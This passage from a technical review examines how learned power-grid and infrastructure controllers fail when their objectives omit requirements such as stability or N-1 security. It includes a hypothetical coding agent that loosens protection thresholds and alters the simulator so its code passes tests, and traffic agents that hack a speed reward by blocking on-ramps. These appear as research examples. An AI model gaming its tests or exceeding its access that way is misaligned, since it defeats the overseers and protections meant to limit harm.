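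The theorem covers only policies that keep to states and actions that sometimes occur under the base policy. Cross and colleagues give an example of why this matters for safety. An agent sets two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a collision, 0. A proxy matches the first three values but gives the collision 1.0. If human signallers never cause a collision, the proxy correlates perfectly with what people want under the signallers' policy, but an agent that optimises the proxy will crash the trains. Similarly, if operators never run generator B at zero, the theorem does not cover a controller that does.

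Another difficulty for grids is that correlation, like the objective, is an average, so rare outages barely affect it. If the base policy keeps too little reserve, a policy that stays close to it will also keep too little.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published an extension in April 2026. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. After scaling, if $P$ is the improvement in the proxy, the policy maximises

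$$rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}.$$

With the same numbers as before, this guarantees an improvement of about 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.175. In experiments on the same kinds of simulator, the method achieved higher worst-case reward than the occupancy penalty and competitive true reward.

Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some states that the base policy rarely or never reached, because the network that estimated the difference between the policies had too little training. More training reduced these visits. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their penalty using the true reward, which a real designer would not have.

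A variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the worst-case reward used only the features in the proxy, and did worse when the evaluation included features that the proxy left out. This is discouraging for omitted requirements, which are by definition missing from the feature list. The more general method still performed well in that test, but its worst-case scores exclude runs that entered states that the base policy does not visit, where the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

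The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on how common its large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* reports that further optimisation still helps when large errors are rare enough, but becomes useless and then harmful as they become more common relative to the variation in the true goal. Blackouts probably fall towards the harmful end, since most are small and a few are enormous, though the result does not come from grid data.

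### Weak optimisation and catastrophe

Training often stops well short of the best possible score, and a weakly optimised controller may do little harm. Moving the first megawatt from B to A leaves a 1 MW shortfall, which operators could probably manage. To stop there deliberately, someone would have to measure the shortfall, and they could then add it to the optimisation problem instead.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give some formal support for weak optimisation. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Their benchmark is the best policy one could choose without knowing anything about the environment or what people want. They prove that however little a proxy is allowed to reveal about the true reward, some proxy, optimised by some amount, beats this benchmark on average. The proof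 requires only that policies tied for the benchmark sometimes turn out to differ in value. It shows that a good stopping point exists, but not how to find it.

For an agent that optimises fully, they prove a lower limit on how much information a safe objective must contain:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big).$$

$I$ is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true reward. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable performance, and $v$ is slightly more than an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ differs from one that lands heads with probability $v$. For each outcome, there is a chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the largest of these chances.

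Marklund and colleagues conclude that the information needed is prohibitive in complex environments, but this depends heavily on the values of $V^\dagger$, $v$ and $p$. If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $v = 0.01$, then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the limit is then 2.3 million bits (around 290 kilobytes). Their much larger figures come from cases in which a safe outcome is so rare that describing one could take terabytes. A battery that can reliably bring frequency to a chosen value has a $p$ close to 1, so the limit falls to a few bits. The theorem therefore gives little reason for alarm about a controller with a narrow task.

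The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. But on a grid, 49.98 Hz and 49.99 Hz are about equally good, and a designer can describe both with one rule. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and expect the designer's problem to remain in complex settings even then. They also treat random behaviour as safe, which is reasonable for an agent that must get its code accepted before it can affect anything, but a poor assumption for a controller with direct access to switches.

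Their own grid example is a hypothetical coding agent of the first kind, which maintains a utility's software. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The protection equipment had limited the harm, and the agent could remove that limit because it had access to the settings. A battery controller that can only set its own power output cannot change those settings.

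*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) proposes a way to distinguish a catastrophe from a merely disappointing result. It compares an agent's average performance with the value if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. The closer performance falls to the second value, the more catastrophic it is. If the two values are 100 and 0, a controller that averages 95 has undone 5% of what people had built up. Because the measure is an average, a controller with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying everything gets the same score as one that reliably wastes a thousandth of the grid's value.

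## A frequency controller that was never asked to be stable

*Frequency Regulation using Data-Driven Controllers in Power Grids with Variable Inertia* (Hidalgo-Gonzalez, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues, 2019) describes a single fixed controller trained to regulate the frequency of a simulated grid whose inertia kept changing. The training objective measured how closely the controller copied a set of optimal control actions, but did not include stability. The learned controller was stable at nine of the ten inertia levels in the experiment and unstable at the lowest. Dobbe and colleagues also use frequency regulation as a case study.

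### The grid and the optimal examples

The experiment uses a standard model called the swing equation. For each node $i$ of the network,

$$m_i\ddot\theta_i + d_i\dot\theta_i = p_i - \sum_j b_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the phase angle, or how far the voltage wave at node $i$ is ahead of a common reference. Its rate of change, $\omega_i = \dot\theta_i$, is the frequency deviation. The node's inertia is $m_i$, and the droop coefficient $d_i$ sets how strongly existing equipment counteracts a frequency deviation. The power injected at the node is $p_i$, and $b_{ij}$ sets how much power flows between nodes $i$ and $j$ for a given difference in phase angle.

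Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues applied this model to a twelve-bus network with three regions. They let the inertia jump between ten levels from 0.2 to 9 seconds, with every node at the same level at any moment. The average level, 2.8 seconds, represents a grid with 28% thermal generation and 72% renewable sources that contribute no inertia. At inertia level $q$, the grid follows $x_{t+1} = A_q x_t + B_q u_t$, where $x_t$ contains all the angles and frequency deviations, $u_t$ contains all the control actions, and each time step is 0.01 seconds.

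To get examples of good control, they solved a linear-quadratic problem, which charges for squared deviations and squared control effort:

$$\min_{u}\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Big(\|x_t\|_Q^2 + \|u_t\|_R^2\Big), \qquad \text{where } \|v\|_W^2 = v^\top W v.$$

The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how heavily each is penalized. The researchers solved this problem for 400 scenarios of 7 seconds. Each scenario began with random deviations and an inertia of 2 seconds, and at each change the inertia could stay the same or move one level up or down. They allowed changes every 1, 4 or 10 time steps, far more often than the hourly changes they describe as an alternative, and call this a stressed case. The solver had each scenario's whole inertia sequence in advance, which no real controller would have.

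### Fitting one rule to all of them

The learned controller has the form $u_t = -Kx_t$, with the same matrix $K$ at every level of inertia. A fixed rule like this is easy to install because it resembles the droop control that grids already use, and it needs no estimate of the current inertia. Least squares chose $K$:

$$\min_{K}\; \sum_{k=1}^{400}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|u_t^{(k)} + K x_t^{(k)}\big\|^2.$$

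The whole training objective is the sum of the squared differences between the optimal actions and the actions that $K$ would have produced in the same states.

If the inertia never changed and the scenarios were long enough, the fit would recover the optimal controller exactly, and so would be stable. But the best $K$ depends on the inertia, so one matrix can't copy the optimal actions at all ten levels. Some error remains, and the objective doesn't distinguish harmless errors from ones that make the grid unstable.

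At a fixed level $q$, the grid under the learned controller follows $x_{t+1} = (A_q - B_qK)x_t$. Each eigenvalue of $A_q - B_qK$ is the factor by which one pattern of deviation is multiplied at each step. If all the eigenvalues have an absolute value below 1, every deviation dies out and the grid is stable. The researchers checked the eigenvalues after training, found two outside this range at 0.2 seconds of inertia, and added virtual inertia to correct this. The table compares both versions with the optimal controller for each level, in percent.

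| Inertia (s) | Cost, learned | Cost, with virtual inertia | Peak deviation, learned | Peak deviation, with virtual inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | unstable | +39.1 | unstable | +106.7 |
| 0.5 | +29.8 | +31.6 | −21.1 | −16.1 |
| 1 | +39.9 | +40.2 | −10.4 | −8.8 |
| 1.5 | +49.2 | +49.0 | −5.4 | −4.3 |
| 2 | +57.8 | +57.4 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| 2.5 | +65.7 | +65.3 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| 3 | +73.2 | +72.6 | +5.9 | +6.5 |
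| 3.5 | +80.2 | +79.5 | +8.8 | +9.5 |
| 5 | +98.9 | +98.1 | +11.9 | +12.4 |
| 9 | +138.1 | +137.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 |

As inertia falls from 9 seconds to 0.5 seconds, the learned controller's excess cost over the optimum falls steadily from 138.1% to 29.8%. Its peak frequency deviation also improves throughout. Anyone who extrapolated from these scores would have expected the controller to do well at 0.2 seconds rather than fail.

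Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues also ran a simulation with changing inertia, starting from a deviation of −0.15 Hz at every node. After about 4 seconds, the inertia dropped to its lowest level for roughly 0.4 seconds. Both the learned controller and the controller that is optimal for 5 seconds of inertia became unstable. The frequency settled again once the inertia rose. This failure therefore doesn't require learning, since a controller an engineer had tuned perfectly for the wrong inertia would also have failed.

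### Why a small fitting error does not imply stability

An invented example with one node shows what can go wrong. Leave out the lines and the droop, and suppose the controller acts every 0.01 seconds with a gain of 50, so that $u_t = -50\,\omega_t$. Then

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \frac{0.01}{m}\,u_t = \Big(1-\frac{0.5}{m}\Big)\,\omega_t.$$

At an inertia of $m = 9$ seconds, the factor is about 0.94, so the deviation shrinks slowly. The controller performs best at $m = 0.5$, where the factor is 0 and one action removes the deviation completely. At the next level down, $m = 0.2$, the factor is −1.5. Each action overshoots, so the deviation changes sign and its size grows by half at every step. A deviation of 0.001 Hz would exceed 3 Hz within 20 steps, or a fifth of a second.

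The fitting error at the lowest level can still be tiny. Suppose the optimal action always removes the deviation in one step, which takes a gain of 20 at $m = 0.2$. For a deviation of 0.001, the gain of 50 gives an action that is wrong by 0.03, which adds 0.0009 to the sum of squares. In the training data the deviation is then zero, so both gains give zero action and no further error is added. In operation, the wrong action produces a larger deviation, which leads to a larger wrong action. Least squares measures the error only in states that the optimal controller reached, and the fitting never involves running the learned controller to see which states its own actions produce.

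Averaging makes such an error likely. In the one-node system, the fitted gain is an average of the optimal gains at the ten inertia levels, weighted by the squared deviations in the training data. The optimal gain, which removes a deviation in one step, is 20 at 0.2 seconds of inertia and 900 at 9 seconds. Any gain between 0 and 40 would be stable at all ten levels, but the average could easily be above 40.

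The twelve-bus grid may have failed in the same way. The horizontal axis of the published eigenvalue plot runs from −1.5 to 1, which suggests that the unstable eigenvalues are negative and that the controller overshoots. Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the controller may be too slow for how quickly frequency changes. This is compatible with overshooting, because a controller that acted more often could correct itself sooner.

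In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct two linear systems, each with its own controller. Each controller stabilises its own system but destabilises the other. From such pairs they build a family of problems in which no method that produces a smooth, deterministic controller can always avoid a large error in operation. Up to a cap, that error grows like $1.05^H$ times the fitting error, where $H$ is the number of steps, so the factor is about 130 over 100 steps. They also prove that if the learned controller makes disturbances die out exponentially, the loss of performance is at most a constant times the fitting error. A small fitting error therefore doesn't show that a controller is stable, although it does limit the loss of performance once that stability has been established.

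Their negative result assumes that the learner does not know how the system behaves. Leaving out stability is harder to justify in the grid experiment, because the researchers had $A_q$ and $B_q$ for every level. As Simchowitz and colleagues point out, one can then restrict the search to stabilising controllers. Srivastava, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and Cortés (2022) later did this in *Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia*, and proved that a fixed stabilising controller always exists in their continuous-time model.

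### Virtual inertia as a repair

With virtual inertia, the control rule becomes $u = -Kx - k\dot\omega$. Moving the last term to the left-hand side of the swing equation adds $k$ to the inertia $m$. The researchers adjusted $k$ until all the eigenvalues at the lowest level were inside the stable range, which gave $k = 0.15$. In the one-node example, this raises the inertia from 0.2 to 0.35 and changes the factor from −1.5 to about −0.43, so the deviation dies out.

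This calculation assumes that the controller can respond to the rate of change of frequency at the very moment it acts. A digital controller has to estimate it from past measurements, for instance as $(\omega_t - \omega_{t-1})/0.01$. With that estimate, the one-node system at $m = 0.2$ follows

$$\omega_{t+1} = -2.25\,\omega_t + 0.75\,\omega_{t-1}.$$

Its two factors are about 0.29 and −2.54. The system is still unstable, and the deviation grows faster than it did without the repair.

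The 2019 paper defines virtual inertia with a minus sign, as above, but its formula for the grid with time steps has a plus sign in front of the estimated rate of change. In the one-node example, the plus sign gives $u_t = -35\,\omega_t - 15\,\omega_{t-1}$, which is the old gain of 50 applied to a weighted average of the last two measurements. The factors then have an absolute value of about 0.87, so the system is stable. If the sign is not a misprint, the added term may have stabilised the grid by smoothing the measurements, which has little to do with inertia. The one-node example can't establish what happened on the twelve-bus grid, but it does show that a term added for safety needs its own stability check, in exactly the form in which it will run.

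The repair had little effect on cost at the nine levels that were already stable. At the lowest level, the peak frequency deviation was more than twice that of the optimal controller, and the peak control action was 87.9% higher. A larger deviation is more likely to trigger the protection that disconnects customers, and a battery can supply only limited power. A stable controller can therefore still cause harm if nobody specified a requirement on peak deviation.

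Real inverters have limits that the simulation leaves out. Virtual inertia from solar inverters is delayed and cannot exceed the inverter's available power reserve, according to *Photovoltaic (PV) Virtual Inertia and Fast Frequency Regulation* (2020). Demonstration projects have shown that the technique works, but *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) notes that it generally needs more sophisticated converters and spare power. A cost-minimising scheduler may well sell that spare power.

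Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues also tried switching virtual inertia on only at the lowest level. This worked in their simulation, and they suggest it to improve performance when operators can detect the critical level. However, Kasis, Timotheou and Polycarpou (2023), in *On the stability properties of power networks with time-varying inertia*, show that changes in inertia can themselves destabilise a grid. Under broad conditions, some pattern of inertia changes at a single bus can turn an arbitrarily small deviation into a large one. They confirmed this danger in simulations of a 140-bus network. Their stability guarantee requires a limit on how fast inertia grows, which a sudden switch could exceed.

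### Removing measurements until the controller fails

A controller that uses measurements from every node needs a lot of communication. *Frequency Regulation using Sparse Learned Controllers in Power Grids with Variable Inertia*, a follow-up the same year by Hidalgo-Gonzalez, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues, adds to the fitting error a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which drives many of them to zero. Two of the twelve buses connect directly and count as one node, so each node's controller could use up to 22 measurements (an angle and a frequency from each of 11 nodes). All the controllers in this study include virtual inertia.

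Cutting the measurements from 22 to 10 made almost no difference. At 0.2 seconds of inertia, the total frequency deviation went from 10.51 to 10.48 and the total control effort from 47.75 to 51.15. With five measurements the controller was still stable, but the effort rose to 463.46. With four, it was unstable at all ten inertia levels. Hidalgo-Gonzalez's dissertation, which includes both studies, reports that the four-measurement controller had dropped every frequency measurement and used only angles. The objective penalized each coefficient and gave no extra weight to the ones that made oscillations die out.

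The follow-up also tested whether the grid stays stable when inertia jumps between levels in any order. A grid that is stable at each level can still become unstable when inertia switches between them. A controller passes the test if a single energy-like quantity can be found that shrinks at every level. Only the controllers with 10 or more measurements passed. The others may still be stable, but the test doesn't guarantee it.

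These stability checks assume continuous time, so they could miss the failure in the one-node example. In continuous time that system follows $\dot\omega = -(50/m)\,\omega$ and is stable at any inertia, because the overshoot occurs only when the controller acts in steps. Hidalgo-Gonzalez acknowledges in the dissertation that the work examined safety only after designing the controller, and that building the guarantees into the design would be better.

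### A missing requirement or missing data

The failure at 0.2 seconds could be due to too little training data. The lowest inertia level was probably not rare in the data, because inertia that moves up, down or not at all with equal probability spends roughly a tenth of its time at each of ten levels in the long run. But every scenario started at 2 seconds, four levels higher. By the time the inertia reached the lowest level, the optimal controller had probably removed much of the initial deviation. Squared errors on small deviations are small, so the lowest level likely had little influence on the fit.

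The follow-up comes close to testing what happens when controllers are retrained with the rare condition made common. Controllers trained only at an inertia of 0.2 seconds brought the frequency back to normal at both 0.2 and 9 seconds, though at 9 seconds they did worse than controllers trained on changing inertia. Controllers trained only at 9 seconds failed at 0.2 seconds. The one-node example shows the same pattern, with a gain of 20 safe at both low and high inertia and a gain of 900 safe only at high inertia. These results favour the data explanation, although the added virtual inertia makes it hard to say how much the data alone achieved.

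The four-measurement controller's failure suggests that its objective lacked a requirement. It was trained on the same varied data as the others, yet it failed at every inertia level, including the common ones. More low-inertia examples would not have changed the objective, which penalised measurements but not instability.

The objective and the training data were probably both at fault. The objective left out stability throughout, and the training data determined where that omission caused trouble. Giving low inertia more weight, or recording how the optimal controller recovers from a wider range of deviations, would be enough if the data were the only problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations can keep errors from compounding, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends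 exploratory data. Better data makes a stable controller more likely, but someone still has to check that the controller is stable.

If stability is a missing requirement, it should be part of the learning problem. Later work on controllers with stability guarantees takes this view, including *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) and *Stability-Constrained Learning for Frequency Regulation in Power Grids With Variable Inertia* (Feng, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024). But the guarantee covers only the inertia levels the designer lists. Feng and colleagues' list starts at 0.5 seconds, so it leaves out the level at which the 2019 controller failed. An earlier study by Hidalgo-Gonzalez's group went down to 0.1 seconds. At that level, ideal virtual inertia of 0.15 would give the one-node system a factor of exactly −1, so its oscillation would never die out.

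### How far the experiment carries over to real grids

The experiment used one small network and a linear model that leaves out voltage changes and the internal behaviour of generators and inverters. Every node could inject or absorb power and had immediate access to measurements from all the others. The results show that a learned frequency controller can fail in this way, but not how often such failures would occur on real grids.

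Equal inertia at all nodes is probably the least realistic assumption. *Understanding Regional Inertia Dynamics in CAISO from Real Grid Disturbances* (Dulal, Olama and Ekti, 2025) found that frequency in some regions of California changed up to six times as fast as across the whole interconnection. A grid with enough inertia on average could therefore contain a region whose inertia is close to the level where the learned controller failed.

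The inertia values were also wrong. According to an erratum in Hidalgo-Gonzalez's dissertation, the simulations used the inertia constant, in seconds, where the equation needs a coefficient that also depends on each node's rated power, so the simulated inertia was lower than intended. According to the erratum, the stability results should still hold because the correction only rescales the matrices. The one-node example gives some reason to doubt this, because if every inertia were ten times larger and the gain stayed at 50, the factor at the lowest level would change from −1.5 to 0.75, and the controller would be stable. But refitting would also change the gain, so only a new run of the experiment would show whether the failure occurs at the intended inertia levels.

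## Evidence from other grid and infrastructure controllers

The frequency controller failed in a simulation, probably partly because of its training data. Cases from voltage control, network switching, road traffic and cooling give a wider view of how much harm omissions cause. A convincing case must show that the incomplete objective caused the harm, for instance by retraining the same controller with the missing requirement included. Few published cases do this.

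### Voltage control on a residential network

Rooftop solar panels can push the voltage on a street above its limit, and most local networks lack the communication links that a central controller would need. In *Data-driven Local Control Design for Active Distribution Grids*, Karagiannopoulos, Aristidou and Hug (2018) trained separate controllers for solar inverters, a battery and a flexible load. Each controller uses only measurements from its own connection point. An offline calculation, known as an optimal power flow, first found the best settings for the whole network. Each controller then learned to reproduce the settings for its own device.

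The program minimised the cost of energy lost in the cables, solar energy curtailed, and reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without delivering energy. Devices can lower the local voltage by absorbing it or raise the voltage by supplying it. A penalty weighted at 1,000 times the price of curtailed energy discouraged the program from exceeding its limits on voltage, the current in each cable, and the imbalance between the network's three phases (the three alternating currents it carries side by side).

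The copying stage had a much narrower objective. For a solar inverter, training essentially minimised

$$\sum_t P_t\,(x_t-\tilde x_t)^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the optimal setting in hour $t$, $\tilde x_t$ is the learned one, and $P_t$ is the solar output. The limits on voltage, current and imbalance do not appear in this formula. They influence the learned controller only through the examples it copies.

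Karagiannopoulos and colleagues tested the controllers over a simulated month on a network with load and solar panels spread unevenly across the phases. The table compares the controllers with standard German grid rules and with an optimiser that has perfect information. The values for voltage, current and imbalance are monthly maximums.

| Result in the study of Karagiannopoulos and colleagues | Limit | Standard rules | Perfect optimiser | Learned controllers |
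|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage (1 = nominal) | 1.04 | 1.069 | 1.04 | 1.045 |
| Cable current (% of rating) | 100 | 119.94 | 100 | 99.49 |
| Phase imbalance (%) | 2 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 2.33 |
| Energy losses (%) | – | 4.60 | 4.42 | 4.45 |
| Solar energy curtailed (%) | – | 0 | 1.08 | 2.03 |

The optimiser ran voltage and current exactly at their limits and imbalance just below its limit, as expected when any margin worsens the objective. A controller that copies such settings imperfectly will sometimes violate a limit. The training examples included safety margins for voltage and current to allow for errors in the solar forecast, but none for imbalance. The learned controllers also overshot the imbalance limit the most, by about 17%, compared with 0.5% for voltage.

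This fits the idea that a missing margin caused the violation, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Balance depends on all three phases, and a device connected to one phase cannot measure the other two, so the controllers may instead have lacked the information they needed. The violations were also mild. They lasted five hours in the month, and the European standard allows imbalance above 2% for 5% of each week, or 8.4 hours. Karagiannopoulos and colleagues conclude that their method significantly improves the balance. That may be true of typical hours, but peak imbalance was worse than under the standard rules.

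Each inverter follows a curve that relates its response to the voltage it measures. The researchers added one requirement by hand, that this curve be monotonic and have a limited slope. A very steep curve can make an inverter overshoot, much like the frequency controller at low inertia. In an earlier version of the method, they imposed these conditions only after training. The battery's controller also responds to voltage, but its training included no comparable limit. The training examples used hourly values, which are far too coarse to capture a fast oscillation.

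Wear is a clearer omission. The objective had no penalty for using the battery, the flexible load or the transformer's tap changer, because the researchers counted the cost of using them when planning the network. The published results don't include the number of tap changes or battery cycles, so it is unknown how much extra wear this caused.

### Switching lines and splitting substations

Transmission grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing the network's topology, which is how its lines and substations are connected. They can disconnect a line, or split a substation so that its connections form two separate groups. Conventional optimisation cannot search the many possible combinations well, so in 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents control a simulated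 grid in five-minute steps.

Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that came out of this work. They list three constraints that operators must always respect: lines stay within thermal limits, voltage stays within a safe range, and generation matches demand. They also say that changing the topology has negligible cost, whereas changing the output of power stations costs money. A reward built from this description would leave out N-1 security and the number of switching actions.

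An invented example shows how an agent could then give up N-1 security. A town draws 60 MW and has two lines. Another 50 MW passes through the town, so the first line carries 110 MW, above its 100 MW rating. If the agent opens the second line, the through flow moves to a different route with room to spare, and the first line drops to 60 MW. All three constraints now hold, and the action cost nothing. But the town, which could have survived the loss of either line before the switch, will now lose its supply if the remaining line fails.

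Training can discourage an agent from leaving a town on one line even if the objective doesn't explicitly include N-1 security. If the simulator often disconnects lines at random, such a town will sometimes black out and the agent will lose reward. How strongly this protects the town depends on how often the simulated lines fail and how much reward the agent loses for a local blackout.

Van der Sar and colleagues also experiment with hand-written rules around the agent. One rule lets the agent act only above an activation threshold, which probably makes it switch less often. Another returns the grid to a reference topology, which can restore connections that the agent opened earlier. Such rules can compensate for something the reward leaves out, but only if a designer has noticed the omission.

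These rewards could plausibly make the grid less secure in simulation, but this harm has not been measured. An experiment could settle this fairly easily by training agents with and without a penalty for lost N-1 security and counting, after every action, how many single failures would overload a line or cut off customers.

### Faster traffic and stranded drivers

The best-known infrastructure example is a traffic simulator in which cars trained to raise average speed block the on-ramps. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on average speed but evaluated them on journey time. In the version Laidlaw and colleagues later used, a controlled car on the ramp stops permanently.

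Suppose eight cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If the first ramp car stops and blocks the one behind it, the other eight can travel at 30. The average speed of all ten cars then rises from 20 to 24 metres per second, even though the two ramp cars never get onto the highway.

Speed cannot fall below zero, so leaving a driver stranded can lower the average speed only by that driver's share. The effect on average journey time is unbounded, because a driver's journey time grows without limit as their speed approaches zero.

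Whether this counts as an omitted behaviour is debatable. The controller failed at its actual task, which was to keep journeys short, so "reward hacking" in the sense of Amodei and colleagues may be a better description. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* classes the switch from journey time to speed as an ontological misspecification, in which the proxy and the true reward use different measures for the same concept. It uses "misweighting" for an objective that includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as one that penalises lane changes too lightly.

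A scope misspecification, in which the objective covers only part of the area or period that matters, is closer to a negative side effect. An example is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The traffic version measured speed only near the merge. Performance on the true reward fell in this variant, as it did when speed replaced journey time and when lane changes were penalised too lightly. In all three, the behaviour changed abruptly, which makes the problem harder to spot early because a slightly weaker controller may look fine.

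These experiments give good evidence about causes because the researchers know the true reward and can train on it. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller on journey time in the same simulator, it performed far better than the one they trained on speed. The second controller's poor performance therefore came from the wrong objective, not the simulator or the training method.

The harm would probably be short-lived on a real road, because drivers stuck behind a stationary car would complain within minutes and someone would switch the controller off. On a grid, no one would complain about missing reserve or a lost backup line until something else broke, so the traffic case may understate how long a side effect could last there.

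### Cooling systems in real buildings

Some of the few published trials of learned controllers on real infrastructure involve cooling systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies, describes live experiments at two sites that aimed to use less energy while meeting constraints on how the buildings run. The team trained the controller offline on existing data because trial and error in an occupied building would be expensive and unsafe.

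*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learned controller used 9% less cooling-plant energy than Trane's existing control rules on a university campus, and 13% less in a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller met the comfort constraints about as often as those rules did, so the savings do not seem to have made occupants less comfortable.

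This is encouraging evidence about a requirement that the designers stated, but it is weak evidence about any they may have left out. For instance, starting and stopping a chiller more often could save energy but shorten the machine's life, and the energy bill and comfort record from a short trial would not show the wear. There is no sign that this happened at either site.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes a controller for Google's data centres that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, uses neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions, and picks the lowest-energy settings that satisfy the safety constraints. The review calls this reinforcement learning. The economics survey does not count it as such without a public primary source, because it could instead be predictive control, which plans ahead with a model. Either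 way, the controller is learned, because its predictions come from data. The review also mentions cooling at the network sites of TELUS, a telecommunications company, and a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe, but no side effect is described for either.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, some for as long as 16 hours. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, present the blackout as a failure of AI. They say that the grid used AI extensively and that its AI systems for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning. In their analysis, the objective gave too low a priority to stability and risk. If they are right, this is the largest known failure of a deployed learned controller with an incomplete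 objective.

The official inquiry, however, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, rapid cuts in output, and generators disconnecting (ENTSO-E, 2026). Neither AI nor learned control is on this list. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the final report of the 49-member expert panel in March 2026.

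The trouble began with two episodes of power swinging back and forth between parts of the grid in the half hour before the collapse. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, operators reduced exports and reconnected lines to damp the oscillations. This worked, but it also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) identifies overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause.

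Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. They were running at a fixed power factor, which means that a plant absorbs reactive power in proportion to the power it generates:

$$Q = P\tan\varphi.$$

Here $P$ is the plant's output, $Q$ is the reactive power it absorbs, and $\varphi$ is a fixed angle. For example, at a power factor of 0.98, $\tan\varphi$ is about 0.2, so cutting output by 500 MW reduces absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power). Because the formula does not include voltage, a plant that follows it absorbs less reactive power when its output falls, even if the voltage is already too high.

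Rising voltage then triggered the protection that disconnects generators. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. A transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost immediately by 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

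### Which plants had to control voltage

The rules differed by type of equipment, but none ensured a fast response to rising voltage. The table uses the panel's findings as reported in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine.

| Equipment | Rule or practice in Spain | Missing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants | Reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | Any response to voltage |
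| Conventional plants | Follow a reactive power reference at least 75% of the time | A specified speed of response |
| Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power | Operators switch them by hand | Automatic switching |
| Emergency load shedding | Disconnect customers when frequency falls | A response to fast voltage rises |

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, confirms that the reactive power reference applied only to conventional generators. The rules required renewable plants to use a fixed power factor, though many could probably have done more to control voltage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. In a statement carried by Strategic Energy, industry associations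 said that the law did not allow renewables to take part in voltage control. Spain changed the relevant procedure on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

The 75% rule for conventional plants has the same weakness as the averaged constraints in a constrained Markov decision process, because both allow violations for part of the time. A plant can depart from the reference for six hours a day and still comply, and the whole collapse took less than 90 seconds. Plants that broke the rule also faced no financial consequence.

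Incomplete rules were only part of the cause of the blackout, because some equipment also broke the existing rules. Several large conventional generators met the reference less than 75% of the time, and many protection settings differed from the requirements. The first transformer tripped when the transmission voltage beside it was 417.9 kV, below the upper limits of both Portugal (420 kV) and Spain (435 kV).

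The choice of which plants to run also mattered. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that the schedule for that day had fewer voltage-controlling units than any other day recorded in 2025, and it lists market-driven dispatch among the contributing factors. When a market selects plants by price, voltage support doesn't count in their favour unless someone pays for it or requires it, so low-cost schedules can leave it out, much as they can leave out reserve in the two-generator example. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review. Both are electricity companies that own power stations in Spain, so they have an interest in how blame is divided, though EPRI states that it assigns none.

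### Whether AI played a part

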